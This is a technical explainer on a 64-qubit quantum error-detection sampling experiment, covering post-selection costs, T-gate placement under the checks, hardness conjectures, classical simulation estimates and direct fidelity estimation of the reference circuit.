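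Nineteen qubits beside the ring were good enough to host a check. The team added checks for all 19 in simulation and estimated the effect of each from 100 million simulated runs. Some checks left the share of accepted runs unchanged, which showed that they detected nothing new, and they slightly lowered the fidelity through hook errors. The team removed these by hand and repeated the search until every remaining check was useful, which left 12 check qubits.

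T gates at arbitrary positions would add conditions that the checks must meet, and Martiel and Javadi-Abhari found that the number of valid checks falls exponentially as such gates are added. The ring's designers therefore chose the checks first and put T gates only where they would not disturb the checks.

### Post-selection and its price

Each run of the ring yields a syndrome, the list of 12 check outcomes. Post-selection keeps the run only if all 12 are 0. *Spacetime Sentinels* (2026) stresses that a fidelity obtained this way is meaningless without the fraction of runs kept, because a stricter filter can raise the fidelity by discarding more runs.

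The 12 checks detect 93% of single faults, close to a distance-2 code, which detects all of them. Compared with the same circuit without checks, they raise the fidelity by a factor of 131 and reduce the sampling rate by a factor of 990. About one run in 2,600 survives, rather than one in 990, because a separate filter for hardware errors that persist over time rejects more than half of all runs even when the circuit has no checks.

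If we treat fidelity as the share of correct runs, the processor produces about 13% as many correct runs per minute with checks as without them (131/990), because the checks add gates and a fault on a check qubit can cause the team to reject a run whose data are fine. But correct runs make up more than a third of the kept runs, compared with 1 in 345 without checks. This helps with any test that needs about 1/F² strings to detect a fidelity F, as linear XEB does at low fidelity. Raising the fidelity 131-fold reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 17,000, so the test takes roughly one-seventeenth of the time, even with 990 times fewer strings per minute. The higher fidelity also makes the samples harder to imitate with the classical methods whose workload is proportional to the fidelity.

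Error mitigation, the usual alternative on today's processors, would not have helped because it combines the results of many noisy runs into a corrected average and doesn't produce individual strings from the ideal distribution. It also needs at least on the order of 1/F² runs, according to Martiel and Javadi-Abhari, whereas ideal error detection needs about 1/F.

### The tenfold reduction in gate error

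Martiel and colleagues also express the improvement as an effective CZ error rate of 0.02%, the rate an unprotected circuit would need to match the quality of the selected runs. They obtained this figure from simulations. The physical CZ gates between data qubits did not become more accurate, and their mean error was 0.18%, about ten times as high.

Elsewhere in the paper, the team attributes the whole drop in fidelity from 1 to 0.38 to about 2,500 gates and calculates an error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ per gate, which is less than a fivefold improvement. But this calculation counts mistakes in reading out the data qubits as gate errors, and the checks cannot detect those mistakes. After the team corrects for readout, the fidelity F is 0.0045 without checks and 0.55 with them. Dividing −ln F by the 2,336 gates gives errors of 2.3 × 10⁻³ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per gate, a ninefold reduction. "Roughly tenfold"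 is therefore a fair description of the reduction in gate error in the runs that survive selection.

### Why post-selection cannot scale indefinitely

Post-selection keeps a much smaller share of runs as the circuit grows. In their 2025 experiments, Martiel and Javadi-Abhari ran Clifford circuits on lines of 14 to 50 qubits. At 14 qubits, they kept one run in five and doubled the fidelity. At 50 qubits, with 2,450 CZ gates, 18 check qubits raised the fidelity 236-fold, but only one run in about 43,000 passed.

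Better checks cannot remove this growth, because even perfect checks would leave only the fault-free runs, and the chance of a fault-free run falls exponentially with the number of gates. If that chance equals the readout-corrected fidelity of 0.0045 for the ring without checks, then a circuit with twice as many qubits and twice as many layers, and so four times as many gates, would have a chance of 0.0045⁴, or about one in 2.4 billion. At 4,000 runs per second, a typical speed for IBM's processors, the team would wait about a week for each string it kept.

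More accurate gates would allow larger circuits before the waiting time becomes too long. *Spacetime mitigation of logical errors* (2026) showed, with 22 data qubits and 27 check qubits, that combining checks with error mitigation can deal with the faults that the checks miss, but this approach yields corrected averages rather than samples. Avoiding the exponential loss of runs requires full error correction.

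## How T gates make the sampling hard without disturbing the checks

The reference circuit ends in a graph state, which gives all 2⁶⁴ strings the same probability, so tossing 64 coins produces perfect samples. To make sampling hard, Martiel and colleagues added 314 T gates at positions where they do not affect the checks. Complexity theory suggests that classical computers cannot sample from large circuits of this type, but the argument rests on two unproved conjectures and does not cover the exact circuits the team ran. For the 64-qubit ring, the team had only estimates for known algorithms, and a better algorithm has since overturned them.

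### The placement rule

A T gate may go on a wire only if every check would miss a Z fault there. In other words, each check's detecting region must have I or Z on that wire, never X or Y. The rule works because T combines doing nothing with applying a Z. Up to an overall phase,

T = cos(π/8) I − i sin(π/8) Z.

A Pauli operation therefore commutes with T exactly when it commutes with Z. A T gate that commutes with all the checks leaves their detecting regions unchanged. The checks still give 0 in a fault-free run and detect the same Pauli faults as before. This holds for any number of such T gates.

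In the one-qubit check from the previous section, the |1⟩ part of the joint state gets an extra Z before the Hadamard gate and an extra X after it.

- With a T just before the Hadamard, the |0⟩ part undergoes HT (read from right to left) and the |1⟩ part undergoes XHTZ. Because T commutes with Z, and HZ = XH, the second expression also equals HT. The outcome is 0, so the T gate is allowed.
- With a T just after the Hadamard, the |0⟩ part undergoes TH and the |1⟩ part undergoes XTHZ, which equals XTXH. XTX puts the phase on |0⟩ instead of |1⟩, so the two parts no longer match. The check reports a fault in sin²(π/8), or about 15%, of fault-free runs. The T gate is forbidden.

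A T gate in the forbidden position would lose runs to false alarms and add no hardness. The check effectively measures whether the Z in the formula for T was applied, and post-selection keeps only the runs in which it was not. In those runs, the data qubit ends up in the state it would have had with no T gate.

For the same reason, a rotation about the X axis is allowed wherever every check misses X faults. The team used only Z rotations because its hardware can perform them without a pulse.

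### Why most T gates come late

Qiu and colleagues point out that whether a T gate is allowed on a wire depends less on how many checks cover the wire than on whether those checks have different Pauli operations there. If no check acts on the wire, T is allowed. If all the checks acting on it have the same Pauli operation, T is allowed only when that operation is Z, which happens about one time in three because X, Y and Z are about equally likely. If two checks have different operations there, at least one is not Z, so T is forbidden.

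Detecting regions widen toward the start of the circuit, so most wires far from the output lie in several regions with different Pauli operations. For the 70-qubit chain, whose check circuit is public, Qiu and colleagues counted how many positions after CZ gates between data qubits allow a T gate. About 4% did in the first 59 layers, 32% in the next ten and 89% in the last layer.

They could not repeat the count for the 64-qubit ring because its check circuit is not public, but the positions of the ring's T gates show the same pattern. Of its 314 T gates, 278 are in the last ten of the 73 layers and only one is in the first 50.

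The circuit's depth strongly affects how many positions allow T gates. Qiu and colleagues used the experimenters' public software to generate random 64-qubit rings with 16 checks. With 32 layers, the detecting regions did not reach the first half of the circuit, and every position there was allowed. With 64 layers, about 6% of the positions in the first half were allowed, and with 96 layers, none were.

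### Removing T gates that do nothing

Some allowed T gates have no effect on the samples. The allowed gate in the one-qubit example is one of them if the qubit starts in |0⟩, because T leaves |0⟩ unchanged. Martiel and colleagues listed the allowed positions directly after CZ gates and removed three kinds of redundant gate:

1. A T gate that is equivalent to a Z-type rotation at the very start of the circuit, where it acts only on |0⟩s.
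2. A T gate that is equivalent to a Z-type rotation at the very end, where it changes the phases of the amplitudes but not the probabilities of the strings.
3. One of two T gates that perform the same rotation. Together they would amount to a Clifford rotation, just as two T gates in a row equal an S gate, so removing one of them leaves more hardness than keeping both.

Each rule applies only if the gate commutes with every other T gate it has to pass. Removing one gate can make another redundant, so the program repeated the search until it found no more, which left 314 T gates.

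Earlier proposals added non-Clifford operations only when preparing or measuring the qubits, so the number of these operations can grow only in proportion to the number of qubits, n. Placing T gates inside a circuit whose depth is similar to its width allows their number to grow as n². The ring uses far fewer than this allows, about five per qubit, most of them near the end.

Martiel and colleagues tested in simulation whether the placement rule makes the final state too simple. They put 100 T gates into circuits with 20 qubits, 20 layers and 10 checks, either only at positions the rule allows or anywhere. They computed the final state's stabilizer Rényi entropy, which is 0 for every state that a Clifford circuit can prepare and higher for states that are less like these. The lowest value with restricted positions was 17.66, and the highest with unrestricted positions was 18.00. The rule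 therefore hardly changes the entropy, but the entropy describes only the final state and does not measure how much work a classical computer needs to simulate the circuit.

The T gates also change the output distribution. In the team's simulations, a number of T gates proportional to n was enough to turn a graph state's uniform distribution into one with nearly Porter-Thomas statistics. A perfect sampler's linear XEB score rose from 0 to about 1, so uniformly random bits no longer solve the task.

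### Why the T gates add almost no noise

A microwave pulse with phase γ rotates a superconducting qubit about the axis cos(γ) X + sin(γ) Y. If a circuit calls for a T gate followed by a rotation about X, the control software can leave out the T gate and shift the phase of the rotation's pulse by 45 degrees instead. This moves the T gate to after the rotation, so the software shifts the phase of every later pulse on that qubit in the same way.

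*Efficient Z-Gates for Quantum Computing* (2016) describes such "virtual" gates as essentially perfect, since they take no time and need no pulse of their own. According to *From virtual Z gates to virtual Z pulses* (2025), the method also requires two-qubit gates that either are driven by microwaves or turn single-qubit Z rotations into other single-qubit Z rotations. CZ meets the second condition because it leaves Z rotations unchanged. At the end of the circuit, the postponed rotation affects only phases, which do not change the measurement results.

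The reference and doped circuits therefore use the same sequence of operations. They differ only in the angle at each T position, which the software sets to 0 for the reference circuit and π/4 for the doped one. Every run has the same timing, and the doping adds no pulse that could be miscalibrated. Martiel and colleagues say the only source of imperfection is the stability of the reference oscillator, and they estimate the error to be below 10⁻⁸.

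Changing the phase of a pulse changes the path that the qubit's state takes during the pulse, which can alter the noise the qubit experiences. The team acknowledged this effect, which can be harmful in repeated pulse sequences designed to cancel errors, but neglected it for its random circuits.

The checks can partly test whether the T gates cause faults. If the T gates caused X or Y faults, the checks would detect many of them, and fewer runs would pass. The team saw no such drop. But pure Z faults at the T gates would not change the pass rate, because the placement rule puts T gates exactly where the checks miss Z faults. The argument that the T gates don't cause Z faults therefore depends mainly on the physics of virtual gates.

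### What complexity theory proves

The hardness proof uses a family of circuits that alternate Hadamard gates on all qubits with layers of CZ gates, and allow a Z rotation by any angle on each qubit after each CZ layer. Martiel and colleagues first show that this family is universal, meaning that it can carry out any quantum computation. When all the rotation angles are zero, repeating the layers enough times returns every qubit to its starting state. If one angle is nonzero, the same sequence performs a single operation, which is a rotation about Z, a rotation about X or an entangling rotation of two neighboring qubits, depending on where the Z rotation is placed. These operations are enough to build any circuit.

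The construction needs far more layers than the experiment had. For a ring of n qubits, where n is a power of 2, the circuit in the proof returns to the identity after 3n repetitions of two CZ layers. For 64 qubits, a single building block therefore needs 384 CZ layers.

Universality implies that computing output probabilities exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A quantum circuit can encode such a count in the probability of one output string. For example, *Logarithmic-Depth Fermion Sampling* (2026), which studies a related scheme, uses a circuit in which a probability equals (1 − s/2ᵐ)², where s is the count and 2ᵐ is its largest possible value. A precise enough value of this probability determines s, but neighboring values can be as close as 2⁻²ᵐ, so a rough estimate isn't enough.

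A sampler does not output probabilities, so the proof needs a link between sampling and calculating probabilities. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) outlines the usual one, a theorem by Larry Stockmeyer. A classical sampler turns random coin tosses into strings, and the probability of a string is the share of coin-toss sequences that produce it. Stockmeyer showed that estimating this share is much easier than calculating it exactly. The argument does not apply to a quantum computer, because its randomness does not come from coin tosses.

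If a classical sampler existed, this estimate would solve #P-hard problems too easily. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly powerful complexity classes that starts with P (problems that a computer can solve efficiently) and NP (problems whose solutions it can check efficiently). Seinosuke Toda proved that exact counting can solve every problem in the hierarchy. A classical sampler would therefore collapse the hierarchy to its third level, as *The magic cost of fermionic randomness* (2026) explains for another sampling scheme. Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy has infinitely many distinct levels. That assumption alone implies that no efficient classical program can sample exactly from every circuit in the team's family.

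The result so far concerns the hardest circuits, which might be rare. To show that typical circuits are hard too, the team links a hard circuit to random ones. The proof replaces each angle α in the hard circuit with α + (1 − θ)β, where β is random. The angles are all random at θ = 0 and have their original values at θ = 1. In between, the output probability is very nearly a polynomial in θ.

Suppose an algorithm computes the probability correctly for at least 8/9 of the nearly random circuits close to θ = 0. A standard error-correcting method can usually reconstruct the polynomial from those answers, even though some are wrong, and then evaluate it at θ = 1. The algorithm would thus solve the hard case, so computing probabilities must be #P-hard for typical circuits too. Strictly, the theorem applies to circuits in which the rotations are replaced with extremely accurate polynomial approximations.

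### The two conjectures and the gap to the experiment

A real quantum computer samples only approximately, so a fair comparison must allow a classical sampler some error too. If the total error is small but spread over 2ⁿ strings, the error in a typical string's probability is a small fraction of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof of approximate hardness therefore requires two conjectures:

1. For typical circuits, estimating an output probability is #P-hard even with an allowed error of 2⁻ⁿ divided by some polynomial in n.
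2. The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse.

Existing proofs of average-case hardness tolerate only much smaller errors than the first conjecture requires. *Logarithmic-Depth Fermion Sampling*, for example, reaches a precision of about 2^(−n log² n) and explicitly does not claim hardness for a constant sampling error. Random circuit sampling has the same gap, and *Hardness and Complexity Transition of Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2026) also assumes average-case hardness as a conjecture.

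The conjecture also has to set a high enough success rate. *The magic cost of fermionic randomness* calculates that guessing the average probability every time is accurate to within 25% in about 19% of cases, a figure that also follows from Porter-Thomas statistics. An algorithm that succeeds only that often may be using no information about the circuit.

The second conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP, which also remains unproved. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) writes that theorists have considered this problem a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The result proves neither of the two conjectures.

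Even if both conjectures are true, the theorem does not prove that the experiment's circuits are hard to sample. Its proof uses rotation angles drawn at random from the full circle, whereas every T gate in the experiment has the same angle and the randomness comes from the choice of Clifford gates. To get from hard circuits to typical ones, the proof changes the angles gradually, which is impossible with fixed T gates. The proof also allows rotations throughout the circuit, while the checks confine most of the ring's T gates to the last layers. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with n but does not give a run time for 64 qubits.

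### The team's estimates for 64 qubits

Martiel and colleagues estimated how much computing it takes to calculate the probability of one output string. They thought this measure favored classical computers, since producing a sample often takes many such calculations. The methods they examined exploit limited entanglement, a small number of T gates, or noise.

For entanglement, they relied on the minimum entropy of 27 from their search of random cuts. In a graph state, this entropy equals the cut rank. A known method takes on the order of 2²ʳ steps, where r is the largest cut rank it encounters while dividing the graph. With r = 27, this is about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps, which is feasible on modern graphics processors. They also checked only a tiny share of the roughly 9 × 10¹⁷ ways to divide 64 qubits into equal halves, and they used the graph state without T gates. The cut rank alone is therefore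 weak evidence that the sampling is hard.

Matrix product states (MPS) store a quantum state as a chain of tables, one for each qubit. The size of the links between tables, called the bond dimension, limits how much entanglement the chain can represent. A program can save memory by dropping the smallest contributions to the state, but in a highly entangled Clifford state all contributions are equally large. If the entropy across a cut through the chain is 32, reaching a fidelity of 0.38 requires a bond dimension of about 0.38 × 2³², or 1.6 billion. T gates make the contributions somewhat unequal, but much less unequal than fully random single-qubit gates do. In the team's simulations of the doped circuit, the run time grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each layer.

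Tensor network contraction is more flexible because it can multiply the tables that represent the gates in any order. The team used an optimizer called Cotengra to search for a good order. Without a memory limit, the order it found produced a table with 2⁷¹ entries, 128 times as many as the 2⁶⁴ amplitudes of the complete state, so the search had not found the most compact method.

Stabilizer decompositions express the effect of T gates as a sum of stabilizer states, each of which is easy to simulate. The best program the team tried, QuiZX, turns the circuit into a diagram and simplifies the diagram as it runs. The team ran it with up to 70 T gates, and its run time grew as 2^(0.327t), where t is the number of T gates. In a separate test with 75 T gates, computing one string's probability took an average of 15 hours on 56 processor threads. According to the fit, going from 75 to 314 T gates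 would multiply the time by about 3 × 10²³. Even the conjectured minimum for approximate methods of this kind, 2^(0.228t), gives about 4 × 10²¹ terms for 314 T gates. Both estimates are based only on the number of T gates, not their positions.

Hybrid methods handle the Clifford gates separately and use an MPS for the rest. One such method could absorb the first 64 T gates with almost no extra computation. After that, the required bond dimension grew as 2^(0.19t). Because MPS run time scales with the cube of the bond dimension, it grew as 2^(0.57t), a steeper rate than QuiZX's.

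Noise can make simulation easier because a program can ignore correlations that the noise would destroy anyway. To match the experiment, however, such a program would have to work at an error rate of about 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ per gate. The published simulations that the team cites went no lower than 6 × 10⁻², about 150 times as high. When the team tried the method on its own circuit with the bond dimension capped at 256, the simulation reached that cap after four layers.

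A classical imitator could also replace some T gates with S gates, which are Clifford gates. Each replacement multiplies the fidelity by about 0.85, so the imitator could replace only about five before the fidelity fell below 0.38. That would still leave 309 T gates.

All these figures are estimates for particular algorithms, not lower bounds on the computation needed for simulation. For example, the team's unrestricted Cotengra search found an order for the 70-qubit chain that needed a table with 2⁴³ entries, but Manabe and colleagues found one that needed only 2³⁵, 256 times fewer. The computation their method needs does not depend on how many T gates the circuit has or where they are. They then judged the ring to be beyond the practical reach of the exact tensor network methods they had considered, but within months Qiu and colleagues sampled it by exploiting the fact that its T gates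 come late in the circuit.

*Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals* (2026) also improved sampling by introducing an exact algorithm that draws a sample by computing 2t amplitudes, or 628 for the ring. An earlier method needed more amplitudes as the number of Hadamard-like gates grew, and the ring has thousands of these gates. The new algorithm weakens the team's argument that sampling takes much more computation than finding a single probability, although it does not make the hardest amplitudes easier to compute.

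## How the fidelity of the reference circuit is measured

The T gates make the ring's output hard to simulate and its fidelity hard to measure. Martiel and colleagues therefore measured the fidelity of the reference circuit, which has the same checks but no T gates. They used direct fidelity estimation (DFE), which measures randomly chosen stabilizers of the ideal state. XEB cannot measure this fidelity, because a perfect sampler of the reference circuit scores 0, as coin tosses do. The DFE estimate, from about 7,660 accepted runs, was 0.38 with a standard error of about 0.01.

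### Fidelity as an average over stabilizers

Measuring a stabilizer always gives +1 on a perfect copy of its state, but sometimes gives −1 on a faulty copy. The average result over many runs is the stabilizer's expected value, which lies between −1 and 1.

Let g be one stabilizer. The operation (I + g)/2 keeps the part of a state for which g gives +1 and deletes the part for which it gives −1. An n-qubit stabilizer state |ψ⟩ is the only state for which n independent stabilizers g₁, …, gₙ, called generators, all give +1. Applying all n of these operations therefore keeps |ψ⟩ and deletes everything else:

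|ψ⟩⟨ψ| = (I + g₁)/2 · (I + g₂)/2 · … · (I + gₙ)/2.

Multiplying this out gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each way of choosing some of the generators and multiplying them together. These products are all the stabilizers of |ψ⟩, including the identity. The fidelity F = ⟨ψ|ρ|ψ⟩ is therefore the average of their expected values in the actual state ρ:

F = (1/2ⁿ) × (sum of ⟨S⟩ over all 2ⁿ stabilizers S).

The Bell state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2 has the generators XX and ZZ. Their product is −YY, so the four stabilizers are II, XX, ZZ and −YY. Suppose a processor prepares this state correctly in 70% of runs, adds a Z fault to the first qubit in 20% and adds an X fault to the same qubit in 10%. A fault reverses the result of every stabilizer it anticommutes with.

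| Stabilizer | No fault (70%) | Z fault (20%) | X fault (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| XX | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| ZZ | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| −YY | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0.4 |

The average of the last column is 0.7, which is the fidelity. ZZ alone would have given 0.8, because it misses the Z fault.

Each fault in the table reverses exactly half of the stabilizers, and this holds for any number of qubits. A Pauli fault that damages the state anticommutes with at least one generator, g. If we pair every stabilizer S with gS, the fault reverses exactly one member of each pair. Damaged runs therefore contribute 0 to the average and undamaged runs contribute 1. The formula holds for any state ρ, not just those produced by Pauli faults, so DFE needs no model of the noise that occurs during the circuit.

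### Measuring a random sample

The ring's reference state has 2⁶⁴ stabilizers, far too many to measure one by one, but a random sample is enough to estimate their average. Flammia and Liu (2011), in *Direct Fidelity Estimation from Few Pauli Measurements*, turned this idea into a general method. For the ring, it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each of the 64 generators and multiply together those that come up heads. This makes every stabilizer equally likely. Keep track of the product's sign.
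2. Run the reference circuit. Then, on each qubit where the chosen stabilizer has an X or Y, apply a gate that turns it into a Z, as H does for X. This is necessary because the processor measures only in the 0/1 basis.
3. Discard the run if any check reports a fault.
4. Count the 1s among the qubits where the stabilizer is not I. Record +1 for an even count and −1 for an odd one, and reverse the result if the stabilizer has a minus sign, as −YY does.
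5. Average the results of the accepted runs for each stabilizer, then average over the stabilizers.

A random stabilizer is equally likely to be I, X, Y or Z on each qubit, so about 48 of the 64 measured bits enter the count.

The team measured 80 stabilizers with 250,000 runs each. It divided each stabilizer's runs equally among 50 versions of the circuit that differed only in the random gates used for Pauli twirling. On average, about two of a version's 5,000 runs passed the checks, and for some stabilizers as many as 10 of the 50 versions had no runs that passed. The team therefore averaged all the passing runs for a stabilizer together instead of averaging each version separately, which weights each version in proportion to how often its runs pass.

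Martiel and colleagues prove that this pooled average approaches the correct value as the number of versions grows. Running the same 50 versions more times would not remove the remaining error. Because all 80 stabilizers share the same 50 versions, an unrepresentative set could shift all the results together. Counting accepted runs alone does not account for this possibility.

### Why 80 stabilizers can be enough

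The accuracy of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. DFE has the same property, because each result is +1 or −1 however many qubits there are. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, implies that

N = (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

accepted runs, each with a freshly chosen stabilizer, are enough to estimate the fidelity to within ε, except with probability δ. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 738, for 10 qubits or for 1,000. The total number of runs still grows with the circuit, because fewer of them pass the checks.

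Reconstructing the whole state, called tomography, takes far more measurement and processing than estimating its fidelity. Flammia and Liu proved that tomography with Pauli measurements needs at least on the order of 4ⁿ/n copies of the state. In an earlier experiment on eight trapped ions, tomography took ten hours of measurement and a week of data processing. Flammia and Liu estimated that their method would need 80 minutes of measurement and a few seconds of processing for the same experiment.

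### The statistical error of the measured fidelity

Measuring the 80 stabilizers took 20 million runs and about 93 minutes of processor time. The acceptance rate was 3.83 × 10⁻⁴, which leaves about 7,660 accepted runs, or 96 per stabilizer. A result that is always +1 or −1 and averages 0.38 has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.38²) = 0.925. Dividing by √7,660 gives a standard error of 0.0106. This matches the reported value of 0.38(1), where the (1) means a standard error of 0.01.

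For the circuit without checks, the team measured 1,000 stabilizers in 9.4 million runs, of which it kept 41%. The same calculation gives an expected standard error of 0.0005, which matches the uncertainty in the reported fidelity of 0.0029(5).

This calculation treats all accepted runs as independent samples, which is accurate only if the stabilizers have similar expected values. In the Bell-state example, the values ranged from 0.4 to 1 because only two faults were possible. A large circuit has thousands of possible faults, and each reverses a different half of the stabilizers, so the faults' effects largely even out. If the ring's bad runs, 62% of the total, were divided equally among 1,000 distinct errors, the stabilizers' expected values would typically differ from their mean by 0.02. Sampling 80 stabilizers would then add a negligible 0.002 to the uncertainty.

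The team used a normal approximation to turn the standard error into a confidence interval. Averages of many independent results tend to follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center. The 95% interval for the reference fidelity is therefore about 0.36 to 0.40. A 95% lower bound uses only 1.645 standard errors because it limits the risk of error in one direction, overestimation. It is also about 0.36.

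The approximation could fail if the expected values varied widely between stabilizers. Suppose the same harmful fault occurred in every run. The fidelity would be 0, but half of the stabilizers would always give +1 and half would always give −1. The estimate would then depend entirely on which 80 the team drew, and extra runs would not improve it.

Hoeffding's inequality covers even such cases, because it assumes nothing about how the values are distributed. If we treat the 80 stabilizers as 80 independent values between −1 and 1, the 95% lower limit is

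0.38 − √(2 ln 20 / 80) = 0.11.

This limit is much weaker than 0.36, but the scenario it guards against would be easy to spot. With 96 accepted runs, the team measured each stabilizer's value with a standard error of about 0.09, which is small enough to reveal a mixture of +1s and −1s.

The limit is also low because the team reused stabilizers across runs. If each of the 7,660 accepted runs had used a fresh stabilizer, the same inequality would have given a limit of about 0.35, almost as high as the limit from the normal approximation.

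### Correcting for misread bits

Some of the −1 results come from misreading a bit at the end rather than from a damaged state. On average, the processor misread a data qubit 0.432% of the time. A single misread bit reverses the parity, so if each bit is misread with probability r, the expected value of a 48-bit parity is multiplied by (1 − 2r)⁴⁸. At r = 0.432%, readout errors alone would reduce a fidelity of 1 to about 0.66.

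Mistakes on different qubits can be correlated, which makes such a product unreliable. The team therefore measured the factor directly, using a method from *Model-free readout-error mitigation for quantum expectation values* (van den Berg, Minev and Temme, 2020). The processor flips a random selection of the qubits just before measurement, and software flips the corresponding bits back afterward. Averaged over these random flips, any pattern of readout mistakes multiplies each parity's expected value by a single number. To find that number, the team measured the same parity on qubits prepared in |0⟩, for which the correct value is 1. If that measurement gives 0.69, for example, a value of 0.38 measured on the circuit is corrected to 0.38/0.69 = 0.55.

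The corrected fidelity of the reference state is 0.55(2). Its standard error is larger than that of the uncorrected value because dividing by 0.69 increases both the estimate and its statistical error.

The team used the uncorrected fidelity of 0.38 for the lower bound and called the result conservative. One reason to prefer the uncorrected value is that the correction applies only to averages. It cannot repair individual strings, and the strings sampled from the hard circuit also contain readout errors. The correction also relies on the calibration, and van den Berg and colleagues note that their method assumes the processor can prepare all qubits in |0⟩. If it sometimes fails to, the calibration counts those failures as readout errors, and the corrected fidelity is too high.

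The uncorrected value probably slightly underestimates the fidelity even for the strings. At the average error rate, the processor reads all 64 bits correctly about 76% of the time. If the state is right in 55% of accepted runs, about 42% of the strings come from the right state and have no misread bits. DFE gives a lower figure because a misread bit can turn a +1 into a −1, which lowers the average more than discarding the run would.

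### Why the method fails for the doped circuit

DFE also works in principle for non-stabilizer states. Let v be the expected value of a Pauli operation P in the ideal state. Flammia and Liu choose P with probability v²/2ⁿ, measure it on the actual state and divide the result by v. The average of these ratios is the fidelity. For a stabilizer state, v is 1 or −1 for the 2ⁿ stabilizers (ignoring their signs) and 0 for every other Pauli operation, which gives the procedure above.

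The state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 has the stabilizers I and X. After a single T gate, X and Y each have an expected value of 1/√2, or about 0.71, so there are three Pauli operators to consider (I, X and Y) instead of two. X and Y also take about twice as many runs to measure, because dividing by 0.71 magnifies the noise.

With many T gates, this spreading continues. The squares of the expected values always add up to 2ⁿ. If that total is spread roughly evenly over all 4ⁿ Pauli operations, a typical value is 2^(−n/2), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 64 qubits. Detecting such a small average in a series of +1s and −1s requires about 2⁶⁴ accepted runs, which would take more than 300 billion years at the rate the ring produced samples.

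*Nonstabilizerness determining the hardness of direct fidelity estimation* (Leone, Oliviero and Hamma, 2022) calculates how the number of runs DFE needs grows with the number of T gates, t. Ignoring constant factors, the average number of runs lies between (4/3)ᵗ and 2ᵗ, until it reaches a ceiling of about 2ⁿ for n qubits. Five T gates multiply the number of runs by between 4 and 32, so the team could still use DFE on a version of the ring with 5 T gates. With 75, even the lower figure is about 2 billion. The paper concludes that DFE is efficient only when the number of T gates grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of qubits, and such circuits are also easy to simulate classically.

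Choosing which Pauli operation to measure is also difficult for a classical computer, because it requires the ideal values, or at least a way to sample according to their squares. The team's program for circuits with a few T gates builds the Pauli operation one qubit at a time, comparing the four options for each qubit. Each comparison requires simulating a circuit with twice as many qubits and four times as many T gates, which for the full ring means 128 qubits and 1,256 T gates.

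*Sublinear Copies Suffice for Fidelity Estimation with Pauli Measurements* (Acharya, 2026) gives the first protocol for which the number of copies needed in the worst case grows more slowly than 2ⁿ. That number can still be impractically large at 64 qubits.

Other measurements avoid the small Pauli values but need better hardware. The doped state still has operations that leave it unchanged, such as (X + Y)/√2 in the one-qubit example. In a large circuit, these are sums of very many Pauli operations. The processor could measure them by running the circuit backward and checking whether every qubit returns to |0⟩, but this would roughly double the number of noisy gates. A swap test, which compares two quantum states, needs few runs, but one of the two states would have to be a perfect copy of the ideal state.

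## How the measured fidelity becomes a bound for the hard circuit

DFE gave a fidelity of 0.38 for the reference circuit but cannot be used on the doped one, so Martiel and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the two. If the noise consists of random Pauli faults, adding T gates can lower the fidelity only through undetected faults that leave the reference circuit's output state unchanged. The team estimated from simulations that this loss is at most about 0.010. Subtracting it and allowing for statistical error gives a lower bound of 0.349 on the doped circuit's fidelity.

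### The theorem and its proof

Let F₁ be the fidelity of the reference circuit and F₂ the fidelity of the doped circuit, both among the runs that pass the checks. Then

F₂ ≥ F₁ − Pr(harmless | accepted).

The last term is the probability that a run of the reference circuit had a harmless fault, given that it passed the checks. All the unwanted Pauli operations in one run count together as a single fault. The checks accept a fault if all their outcomes are still 0. An accepted fault is harmless if its operations combine into a stabilizer of the reference state, and harmful otherwise. A harmful fault leaves the reference circuit in a state that has no overlap with the ideal one.

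The proof assumes that the noise consists of Pauli faults, that each fault is equally likely in both circuits, and that the T gates add no faults. It then compares the two circuits fault by fault.

1. Both circuits accept the same faults. When an X fault passes through a T gate, it leaves behind an extra quarter turn about the Z axis. This rotation commutes with the checks for the same reason that the T gate does, so it cannot change their outcomes.
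2. A run without faults produces the ideal state in both circuits and contributes 1 to both fidelities.
3. A run with a harmful fault contributes 0 to the reference fidelity. It cannot contribute less than 0 to the doped fidelity, so doping cannot cause a loss here.
4. A run with a harmless fault contributes 1 to the reference fidelity and between 0 and 1 to the doped fidelity. Only these runs can cause a loss, and each can lose at most 1.

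Suppose that 1,000 runs pass the checks, of which 370 have no fault, 10 have a harmless fault and 620 have a harmful one.

| Accepted runs | Number | Contribution to reference | Contribution to doped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 370 | 370 | 370 |
| Harmless fault | 10 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Harmful fault | 620 | 0 | 0 to 620 |

The reference fidelity is 380/1,000 = 0.38, and the doped fidelity is at least 370/1,000 = 0.37. This lower bound is the share of accepted runs with no faults. DFE cannot measure that share directly because it cannot distinguish a run with a harmless fault from a run with none.

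On a single qubit, a T gate can make a harmless fault harmful. The state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 has the stabilizer X, so an X fault leaves it unchanged. If a T gate acts before the fault, the expected value of X drops to 0.71, and the fault reduces the fidelity from 1 to 0.71², or 0.5. The T gate has the opposite effect on a Y fault, which reduces the fidelity to 0 without the gate but only to 0.5 with it. The team leaves such gains out of the theorem because it needs only a lower bound. The proof does not depend on the angle of the T gate, so the bound holds for any Z rotations at the same positions.

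Comparing how often the two circuits pass the checks only weakly tests whether the T gates add faults. Suppose each T gate causes X, Y and Z faults with probability ε apiece, and k of the T gates lie in some check's detecting region. The checks then reject runs with X or Y faults at those k gates, which lowers the pass rate by a fraction of about 2εk.

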